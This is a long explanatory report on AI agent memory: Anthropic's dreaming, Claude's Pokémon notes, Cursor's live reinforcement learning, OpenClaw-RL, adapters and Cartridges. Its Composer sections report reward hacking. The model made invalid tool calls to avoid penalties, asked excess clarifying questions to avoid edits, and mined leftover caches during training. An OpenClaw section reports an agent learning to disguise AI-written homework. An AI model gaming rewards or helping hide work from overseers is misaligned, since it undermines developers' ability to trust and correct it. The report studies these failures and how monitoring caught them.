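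An operator can archive a whole store or delete it permanently. Archiving makes the store read-only and prevents new sessions from using it, and according to i-SCOOP it cannot be reversed. Deletion removes the store with all its memories and their versions. Session logs are separate from the store, so an operator that has to erase a customer's data must erase it from the logs too.

### Dreaming: revising the notes between sessions

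An agent that takes notes while it works has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need, and it may misunderstand what it sees. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to check the notes later, which it calls dreaming. While no user is waiting, a model rereads the notes and the records of past sessions, then rewrites the notes. Unlike Google's "sleep" method, dreaming changes only text.

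The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes how a dreaming job works. The operator selects a memory store, a model and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions. The model reads them in the background and builds a new, reorganized store without the duplicate and outdated entries, leaving the original intact. The operator pays the usual price for the tokens.

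Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that the model looks for patterns a single agent could not detect, such as a mistake several agents keep making or a preference a whole team shares. The operator can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming, which helped them remember workarounds for particular file types. The announcement gives no starting rate, but such a large increase is possible only if the agents had been failing most of the time.

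Dreaming would be most useful to the support agent if the agent had misread Monday's conversation. Suppose the account manager had raised the limit for a different hotel. The dreaming model would compare the note with the transcript, find the other hotel's name and correct the note. This check would not catch a mistake by the account manager, because the $500 figure is also in the transcript.

Dreaming could even undo the operator's own changes. An operator might change the note back to $200 by hand and later run dreaming over the same sessions. If the model gives more weight to the transcript than to the note, it could restore the $500 limit. It could also bring back a detail that the operator deleted from the notes but not from the session log. The operator can guard against this by leaving Monday's session out of the job, or by writing in the note who corrected the limit, when and why.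 Keeping the original store also helps, but only if somebody notices that the new one is wrong.

### What Claude models wrote down in Pokémon Red

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on November 6, tests these parts in several experiments. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박, 2026) sets out the four layers that Anthropic distinguishes: the session transcripts, the notes that an agent selects from its experience, linked pages organized by topic, and a short text that each session receives at the start.

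In one experiment, Claude models played Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player earns badges by defeating eight gym leaders. Each model had a folder for its notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had written ten files and earned four badges.

机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the experiments, explains the difference. Sonnet 3.7 opened a new file for every battle, item and character it met. The state of the game kept changing, so these files were soon out of date, and the model spent more and more time on them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded only what the game would not show it again. It left out its money and position, which were on the screen, and kept its current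 goal, plans for the gym battles, routes between places, and lessons about how the game works.

Because the notes are readable, an operator can see that one of these lessons rests on a single success. Fable 5 had thrown seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and all had failed. It then changed the rhythm of its button presses and caught the Magikarp at once. It wrote down a rule to do the same after three failures in a row, and gave this catch as the reason. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so the rule may be no more than superstition.

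Fable 5's lead in badges is weak evidence for its note-taking style. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, notes that Anthropic describes one run per model, which is not a statistical comparison. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model overall than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have gone further with any kind of notes. Opus 5.5, which also kept a small set of notes and revised them as it played, finished the game.

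Anthropic saw a similar change in a database task from Continual Learning Bench, where memory raised Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and how the model had checked it. These later notes are easier for an operator to judge, although the models wrote them that way to answer the next question, not to help a human reader.

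Operators who dictate what goes into the notes may make an agent's memory less useful. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. The company now gives its strongest models only brief guidance and lets them choose what to record.

### A wrong note and its correction

The clearest example of an error persisting through Claude's notes comes from later in the game, when the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Claude used a Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their Pokémon, as a landmark. The building stands by the western entrance, but Claude noted that it was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded Mt. Moon as finished.

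Claude then walked off the ledge and landed back on the road it had come from. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided it had gone too far west. With the wrong note in place, it fell three times. After the third fall, Claude wrote that it should stop, but it received an automatic reply to continue. It retreated to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the mountain.

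Anthropic also ran dreaming on the folder with the wrong note. The model compared the note with the session transcript, found the contradiction and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back to the mountain. It reached Cerulean City after a little under 2,000 steps, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026).

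The researchers ran dreaming on a folder that contained a serious error, and the transcript held the evidence against it. The test demonstrates the mechanism well, but it does not measure how often dreaming finds such errors or introduces new ones.

### A wiki built from 350,000 documents

Dreaming can also build a new body of text. Anthropic used it to turn the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May, into a wiki of linked pages on different topics. The documents consisted of about 350,000 files, or some 420 million tokens. Agents running Claude Opus 5 worked on the wiki in 128 sessions, each continuing from the last. They explored the files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the original documents. Each agent could see what the others had done in a shared log.

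Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the documents and graded the answers against a list of criteria. Using the wiki alone, Claude met 13% of the criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128, compared with 53% when it searched the documents without a wiki. Claude did best with both search and the wiki. Its score rose from 54% to 61% as the wiki grew, and it used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone.

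Those savings would offset the tokens used to build the wiki only after many questions. Reading every document just once would have taken 420 million tokens, as many as the wiki saves over 21,000 questions. The agents may well have read much less than that, but they also had to write and check the pages. Most operators would therefore need better answers to justify such a wiki. Here the improvement over search was eight percentage points, in a test of only 25 questions.

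The benefit was larger when Anthropic tested Claude on documents about company mergers from a legal benchmark called Harvey LAB. More than half of the 24 questions required information from several documents, and many also called for judgment or arithmetic. Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki probably helped because it already had the scattered facts on one page. In another task from the same benchmark, search could usually find each required fact in a single document, and the wiki brought no clear benefit. The support agent's usual question, what one hotel's refund limit is, resembles the questions in this second task.

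Two of the wikis had problems that would matter to an operator. In one task, Claude turned ten documents with 115 KB of text into a 68-page wiki with 203 KB. The wiki was meant to make the documents easier to use, but it was 1.77 times as long.

In the other, several agents entered the terms of a set of contracts in one shared table and overwrote one another's work. A legal briefing based on this wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Anthropic advertises its hosted memory stores as safe for several agents to use at once, though the agents in this experiment may not have been using them. Someone reading the finished table would have seen no sign that any terms were missing.

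Claude then analyzed the failure and proposed new instructions for building the wiki. Each contract now got its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. The briefing based on the new wiki covered more of the facts. The new pages also make the memory easier to oversee, because a person can compare each quotation with the contract.

### Whether a person can still read the store

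Text files are readable in principle, but an operator has limited time, and the amount of text can vary widely. In the game notes, Sonnet 3.7's files came to almost a million characters, which would take a person about eleven hours to read at 250 words a minute. Fable 5, the stronger model, played much better and left ten files of about 43,000 characters in total, which would take about half an hour.

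At the same speed, a person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read the Stainless documents, so nobody can check the wiki against all of its sources. An employee can still spot-check it by picking a page, following its links and comparing a few statements with the originals. This may be enough to estimate how reliable the wiki is overall, but it will not find a particular wrong statement unless the employee happens to pick the page that contains it.

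The amount of text matters less if the operator knows what to look for. A wholesaler with thousands of customers can search the memory store for the hotel's name and read one short file. An error that nobody suspects yet is harder to find. Claude's note about the Pokémon Center was short and clear, but a person who did not know the map would not have noticed anything wrong with it. Somebody had to compare the note with the transcript to find the mistake. Readable notes make that comparison possible, but for a large store only another model could practically do it.

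That check also costs money. Qubit reports that, because dreaming uses so much computation, Anthropic's researchers suggest checking notes more often if they go out of date easily or if the agent uses them a lot. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it leaves rarely used notes, such as a refund limit for a hotel that writes twice a year, unchecked for longer.

Another option is to review only the changes. The old store remains after dreaming, so the operator can compare it with the new one line by line, using the software programmers use to compare versions of code. This works well when the model corrects a single figure, but if the model also renames files, merges pages and moves details, the comparison marks a lot of text as changed even where the meaning is the same. An operator could ask for corrections and reorganization in separate jobs, but would have to pay for both.

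Leaving the notes alone is also risky. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which an agent could add to its memory but not revise it. After the facts had changed, it scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on agents that run continuously, which found that researchers pay more attention to storing and retrieving information than to controlling, repairing or discarding it.

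The notes an agent receives at the start of every session deserve the most attention, because a mistake in them affects every task. Claude does not have to search for these notes or even know that they exist. They have to be short, because Claude follows long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code's automatic memory therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of a file called MEMORY.md, which serves as an index to the rest. During dreaming, the model moves details out of this top layer and leaves links in their place. An operator can realistically read 200 lines every week.

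A correct note has no effect if it never reaches the agent. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a system that had stored a rule for every puzzle that came up repeatedly in a test. It selected six memory entries before it saw each puzzle, and the right rule was among them in only 40 of the 154 cases where it could have been. Agents that open their own files can fail in a similar way. In Anthropic's database task, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. An operator who finds the correct $200 limit in the hotel's file must therefore also check the session log to see whether the agent opened the file before it paid the refund.

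## Cursor's coding model: weight updates from users' sessions

An agent has to find and open the right file to use a lesson stored there, but a habit trained into its weights applies in every session. Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Claude Code, is the clearest example so far of a company that updates a commercial model's weights based on how customers use it. It first did this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In 2026 it extended the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands.

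### Tab: learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It handled over 400 million requests a day when Jain (2025) described its training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's actions receives a numerical reward and training makes actions with a high reward more likely.

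Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

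The training then follows the gradient of the average reward *J*:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a | s, θ)].

Here *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is the model's suggestion, R is the reward, and π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that suggestion. E is the average over the model's suggestions. The program takes these suggestions and shifts the weights to make the accepted ones more probable and the rejected ones less so, in proportion to the reward. It does this without anyone supplying the right answer, which teaching a model the hotel's refund limit by fine-tuning would require.

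The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

Cursor could have filtered the model's suggestions instead of changing the model. GitHub's Copilot did this in 2022, with a small separate model that used 11 features, such as the programming language, to score each situation and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Jain's team preferred to use what Tab had already learned about code, which is a more general approach. But a person can inspect a filter with 11 inputs and change its threshold, while Tab's threshold is somewhere in its weights.

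Cursor releases new versions so often because the formula holds only for suggestions from the model being trained. After an update, the existing data comes from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new one to users to collect more. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### From a programmer's reaction to a new version of Composer

Most of Composer's training happens before release, in simulated coding sessions. Cursor can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the person who directs the agent is much harder to simulate. Federico Cassano of Cursor also says, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains the agent on real sessions.

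Suppose a programmer at the wholesaler asks Composer to raise the refund cap in the order system, and Composer edits a file. The programmer may keep the edit or complain that it changed the wrong table. Cursor's software on the programmer's computer records such reactions, and Cursor's servers turn them into rewards. The training program uses billions of tokens of interactions with the current version to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the updated model through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. If performance has not dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version. It repeats this cycle about every five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

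Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, test period or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much these gains matter. The first two measures are also close to the reactions that the training rewards. If a programmer keeps an edit with an unnoticed bug, it counts as a success.

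The larger jumps between named versions seem to come from conventional training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a CursorBench score of 61.3% for Composer 2, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on code and in simulated sessions. The gains from live and conventional training are not measured on the same scale, but live training looks more like a way to refine a model between releases than a replacement for building a better one.

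### General habits and a firm's own facts

Cursor trains one Composer for all its users, so the wholesaler's session is a tiny part of each update. A 200,000-token session would be one ten-thousandth of a 2-billion-token batch. The reward also carries little information, since it can reflect that a programmer rejected an edit but not that the hotel's limit is $500. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, even two dozen varied examples per fact often weren't enough, so the model will almost certainly retain nothing usable from one mention in one session.

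Habits are different because thousands of sessions can push the weights in the same direction. If many programmers object when the agent edits files they only asked about, Composer can learn to do that less often. It will then behave better at the wholesaler too, even though it has learned nothing about that company.

Composer finds firm-specific facts by searching the code, and its prompt includes the user's earlier messages and information about recent files. So in this product, weight updates have not replaced readable text.

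Training can also change how a model writes its own notes, such as the summaries Composer writes for compaction. In Composer 2's simulated training, the reward for the finished task also applied to these summaries, which made the model less likely to write ones that lost critical information. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than compaction with a separate prompt. But this reward favors summaries that help the model finish the task, whether or not a person can follow them.

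Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer that are each trained on one organization's sessions. Training such a version, or a separate adapter for each firm, would come closer to learning about one customer.

### How Composer exploited its reward

A model can learn to exploit any difference between the reward and what users want, and Jackson and colleagues report two cases. In one, Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, for example when trying to read a file. A discarded example has no effect on the weights, whereas a failed attempt at the task brings a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

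In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could not be penalized for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often the right thing to do, so no single question would have looked suspicious. But the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

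Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users who need working code will complain. This argument holds for failures that users can see, but is weaker for a security flaw that surfaces a year later. They report that they found even the surplus of questions through a chart of editing rates, not through complaints. They also say the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both cases arose because it did not.

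Simulated training has the same problem. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these cases using AI agents that monitor training.

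Composer's rule about asking questions was not written down anywhere, unlike Claude Fable 5's dubious Magikarp rule, which an operator could read in its notes. Cursor could discover Composer's rule only from the model's behavior, and only because the company was tracking the right metric.

### Training on what the user said next

A reward of plus or minus one discards much of what users tell an agent. If the account manager writes "you should have checked the order before paying", the reply shows both that the agent made a mistake and what it should have done. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains on both, and applies it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights.

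The agent answers as usual while a second model, the judge, reads the user's next message. The judge scores the agent's previous response as good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0). If the message contains a usable correction, the judge also turns it into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Check the order before approving a refund." The system adds this hint to the original prompt and has the same model compute how probable each token of its original response would have been with the hint. Each token then gets the value

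A = r + log π(token | prompt + hint) − log π(token | prompt),

where *r* is the judge's score. This value takes the place of the reward in training. With the hint in the prompt, the words that approve the refund become less probable, so their value falls and the training makes them less likely. Neutral words, such as a greeting, hardly change in probability. After training, the model should behave as if it had received the hint, even when no hint is there. The system updates the weights after every 16 usable samples and keeps serving the user in the meantime.

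For the main test, a language model played a student who uses OpenClaw for math homework and does not want anyone to find out. The same language model rated how well the agent's first answer to each problem suited this student, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average ratings over 36 problems were:

| Training signal | Before training | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
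| Hints only | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The hints clearly made the difference, but used alone, they took longer to work because few messages contained a usable correction. Before training, the agent bolded its answers and numbered its steps. Afterwards, it wrote a plain, casual paragraph like one a student might hand in.

In a second test, a simulated teacher used OpenClaw to grade this AI-written homework and wanted friendly, specific comments. At first the agent wrote only "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote five short paragraphs of praise, each ending in an emoji.

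These experiments are small and use simulated users, and the ratings measure style, not whether the math is right. But they show how quickly an agent can adapt to one person, including in ways that person's teacher would object to. The reward came from the student, so the training didn't account for the teacher's interest in knowing who did the work. If the agent had kept notes, it would probably have written one like "make the homework look human-written", which an operator could have found and deleted. Training leaves no such note, so the operator can see only that the model writes casually.

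A later version of the paper still describes a student who hides their use of AI. But its instructions for the simulated student now forbid asking the agent to hide its help and tell the student to ask for explanations instead, so it is unclear which behavior the later results reflect.

That version also compares the weight updates with Mem0's store of extracted facts. Weight updates did better when several simulated users shared one model. When each user had a separately trained model, the two methods did about equally well, though weight updates were slower for one user, the student. A store of notes was thus roughly as good as weight updates for learning one person's preferences, which is the case closest to the support agent's.

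Wang and colleagues name two unsolved problems with deployment. Users could poison the model with misleading corrections or malicious instructions, and a model trained on one person's conversations may encode private information that attackers could try to extract.

### Other companies by late 2026

Cursor uses a similar technique. For Composer 2.5, it inserted short hints where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of available tools after the model called one that did not exist. It then trained the model to act without the hint as it did with it. Cursor describes this as part of training before release, not as learning from live users. Two papers from October 2026 also train agents on reactions that the agents never see in use. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns a simulated user's thoughts and replies into coaching notes, and *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026)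 trains a tutor on the reactions of simulated students.

There is little public evidence that other companies train on live sessions. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open-source project RLinf, called Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service. RLinf modeled its own code completion work on Tab. Prime Intellect, a training infrastructure provider, offers a platform for improving agents with production data. A company can start from an open model such as Kimi K2.5 instead of building its own, but it needs enough users to fill a large batch every few hours.

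It is uncertain whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the tool became Grok Build on November 30. The two companies now train their Grok models together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists curated data, examples generated by the previous model and reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, but does not mention feedback from live sessions.

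### What the developer and the operator control

Cursor, as the developer, keeps a good deal of control. During Composer 2's simulated training, it saved the weights at every step and tagged the training data with the version of the model that produced it. The model has about a trillion weights, but the changes from one step to the next compress to a few gigabytes, so a long series of versions takes little storage. Cursor also tests behavior that coding scores would miss, such as whether the model leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question about it. With such records and tests, a developer can block a bad version or restore an earlier one. Jackson and colleagues describe the tests before each live release but do not mention ever returning to an earlier version.

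If Cursor found that Composer had picked up a bad habit thirty versions ago, restoring the version before it would also discard everything useful the model had learned since then from all users. In both reported exploits, Cursor changed the reward and kept training instead of restoring an earlier version.

The wholesaler, which operates the agent its programmers use, controls much less. It can write instructions for the agent, review its edits or choose a different model. But the name "Composer 1.5", introduced in February (Cursor, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026), covered a series of versions, which at the fastest pace would number 33 in a week. Jackson and colleagues describe no version numbers visible to customers and no way to stay on one version. If Composer asks more questions on Thursday than it did on Monday, the wholesaler can't tell whether the model has changed or the task is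 just less clear, and any tests it ran on Monday may no longer apply.

Neither company can tell from Composer's weights which session led to a particular behavior, whereas Anthropic's audit log links each note to the session in which it was written. A weight update combines the effects of billions of tokens into one change to each weight. To measure what one session contributed, Cursor would have to repeat the training without it and compare the two models. That would measure the session's effect on only one update. The next batch of data comes from people using the updated model, so leaving out one session could change every later conversation.

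The records may also be lost. Wang and colleagues' system logs every conversation, score and hint as it happens, but deletes the log at each weight update so that the log always matches the current version of the model. An operator who wanted to know where the casual homework style came from would have to change that setting before training began.

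## Adapters, trained caches and Google's Hope: memory in separate trainable parts

Cursor's updates change one model that all its customers share, so Cursor can't use them to teach the model one wholesaler's refund limits. A developer can instead freeze the main model and train a small separate part for each customer. The wholesaler's part would hold its contracts and policies as numbers, and the agent could answer from them without searching.

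### Early comparisons of fine-tuning and retrieval

Early experiments gave little reason to train facts into a model at all. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training data of the models they tested ended. They either trained each model further on Wikipedia text about these events or retrieved passages from that text and put them in the prompt. The percentages of correct answers were:

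| Model | No help | Retrieval | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on ten paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Training on the plain text barely helped two of the models and made Llama 2 worse. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage helped all three, but retrieval helped far more. The fine-tuned models also did worse than the original models when both used retrieval, so the training had apparently made them worse at using retrieved text.

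Retrieval can also fail. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, notes that models do not reliably follow retrieved text, especially when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

Since then, researchers have changed both the training data and the part of the model they train. Newer methods train on many generated questions and answers about the documents instead of the raw text. But variety alone is not enough, because in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment even a model trained on two dozen varied examples per fact did far worse than one with the fact in its prompt.

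### Low-rank adapters

The most common separate part is a low-rank adapter, usually called a LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. At each step the model multiplies a list of numbers by such a matrix, *W*. A LoRA leaves *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Training therefore adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as *W* contains. The adapter is small because *A* reduces the 4,096 input numbers to just 16, which *B* turns into a correction to the output of *W*.

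An operator can store *B* and *A* in a separate file. Removing them restores the original model exactly, and one copy of the main model can serve many customers, each with a different adapter.

However, a small adapter can have large side effects, because its correction applies to every token the model processes, including in conversations unrelated to refunds. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, give this as the reason LoRAs do not prevent forgetting. If an adapter trained on the wholesaler's contracts makes the agent worse at arithmetic, removing it will restore the arithmetic, but the agent will also lose what it learned about the contracts.

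### Cartridges: a trained cache in place of the documents

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, instead put the memory into the KV cache, the store of keys and values that a model builds up as it reads. A document of 100,000 tokens normally fills 100,000 positions in this cache. They replace it with a much shorter cache, for example of 2,048 positions, which they call a Cartridge. Its keys and values start as those of the document's first 2,048 tokens, and gradient descent then adjusts them while all of the model's weights stay frozen.

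At first they trained the cache to predict the next token of the document. It memorized the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did poorly on other kinds of questions. With the wholesaler's contracts, such a model might recite a clause but be unable to compare two clauses.

In self-study, the model generates its own training data. A program puts a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens into the context window with one of five kinds of general instruction, such as to ask a question or request a summary. One copy of the model writes a message about the chunk, and another copy, which also sees the chunk, replies.

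The program then runs two versions of the same model over this conversation. The teacher has the chunk in its context, while the student has only the Cartridge, *Z*. Training adjusts *Z* to minimize

Σ D_KL( p(next token | chunk, conversation so far) ‖ p_Z(next token | conversation so far) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens of all conversations. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two versions give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. If the chunk is the hotel's contract and the question is about its refund limit, the teacher gives "$500" a high probability, and the cache changes until the student does too. The student also learns from the probabilities of all the other tokens the teacher considered. On a translation test, this raised the score from 24.9 to 33.5 out of 100, compared with ordinary next-token training on the same conversations.

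On LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records, a Llama model with 3 billion weights did as well with a Cartridge as with the full text, while using up to 10 times less memory. On QASPER, which asks about research papers, it used up to 100 times less. Across the tests, Cartridges used an average of 38.6 times less memory and let a server produce about 26 times as many tokens per second.

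The translation test used a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, and a Llama model with a 128,000-token window. The Cartridge could cover the whole book because self-study works through a text in chunks. It scored 11 points higher than a prompt containing the first 130,000 tokens, but only matched a prompt with 60,000 tokens that people had selected for the task. Choosing the right text therefore worked as well as training on all of it. The main experiments compared Cartridges with full, shortened and summarized text and with another cache compression method, but not with a retrieval system.

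Cartridges interfere less with the model's other abilities than LoRAs do. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored the same material in LoRAs of increasing size, from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With Cartridges of 0.15 to 0.96 GB, it fell only to 54.3%. This is probably because a Cartridge adds material for the model to attend to, while a LoRA changes how the model processes everything.

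An operator can also combine Cartridges. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one Cartridge on each of two companies' annual reports. With both loaded, the model answered questions about both reports better than it did with one Cartridge or with text truncated to fit its context window. The wholesaler could train one Cartridge for its general policies and another for each large customer.

Training a Cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, so it makes sense only if many questions concern the same documents and those documents rarely change. When the hotel's limit goes up on Monday, the Cartridge contains the old figure until somebody retrains it. The operator could add the new figure to the prompt, but the model would then have both figures, as it does when a long transcript contains an old and a new limit.

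Three papers followed up on this method in 2026. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* presents a different way to produce compact caches and uses Cartridges as a baseline. *Cartridges at Scale* extends the method to large document collections. *Cartridges++* addresses caches that disrupt the model's answers to questions unrelated to the documents. One version mixes general instructions into the training data, and another uses examples of relevant and irrelevant questions to decide when the cache applies. The paper's datasets each have about 131,000 to 640,000 question–answer pairs, so the training material can be far longer than the documents.

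### Updating only a few memory slots

Researchers have several older remedies for catastrophic forgetting. One is replay, in which they mix examples from earlier training into the new data. This works, but the amount of old material keeps growing, and Goyal and colleagues add that storing it can raise privacy concerns. Another is to penalize changes to important weights. An article from IBM gives the example of elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. In its standard form, the training program minimizes

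L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the old value of weight *i*, Fᵢ estimates how much the old abilities depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still move an important weight, but only if that lowers the loss on the new data enough to outweigh the penalty. Developers can also add weights for new material, as they do with adapters.

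Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried a more direct approach by training only the weights that are specific to a new fact. An ordinary transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which uses all its weights for every token. They replaced one of the 22 feed-forward blocks in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, and the value is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model makes four parallel lookups, finds the 32 slots with the best-matching keys in each, and uses a weighted average of their values.

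Some of these slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and changing them would damage other abilities. The training program therefore ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

score(i) = (slot i's share of lookups in this batch) × log[(N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1)].

*N* is the number of background batches of general text (1,000 in the main experiments), and *nᵢ* is how many of them use slot *i*. A slot scores high if the model uses it heavily for the new fact but rarely for anything else. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

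Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with a LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. These are percentages of a low starting score, probably close to the 0.14 out of 1 that the ordinary version of the model scored when the learning rate was too low to teach it anything. The figures may not hold for a larger model, which would have more knowledge to lose.

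The method also requires a memory layer, which standard models don't have. Goyal and colleagues took an existing Qwen model with half a billion weights, replaced three of its feed-forward blocks with memory layers, and trained these layers on general instructions until the model worked properly again. The same four researchers later tested such a model on medical exam questions. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, report that its score rose by 2.5 percentage points while two measures of its other abilities stayed within about a point of the original. In this test, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot more but also learned more.

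The slots also show roughly where a fact is stored. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model used both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it. For the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, they found 169, and updating 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

They acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today. In the longer term, they want agents to get better at work such as coding, where it is hard to know which past experience to look up.

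### Hope: parts that learn at different speeds

Google Research presented a more far-reaching redesign in November 2025. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. A standard transformer has only the fastest and slowest speeds. Attention responds to every new token, but its contents last only as long as the context. The feed-forward blocks keep what they learned in training and stay fixed afterwards. The prototype, Hope, adds speeds in between.

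It does this with a chain of feed-forward blocks that continue to learn while the model is in use. Block ℓ collects gradients over a chunk of C_ℓ tokens and then updates its weights:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ η ∇L(θ_ℓ; x_t), summed over the last C_ℓ tokens.

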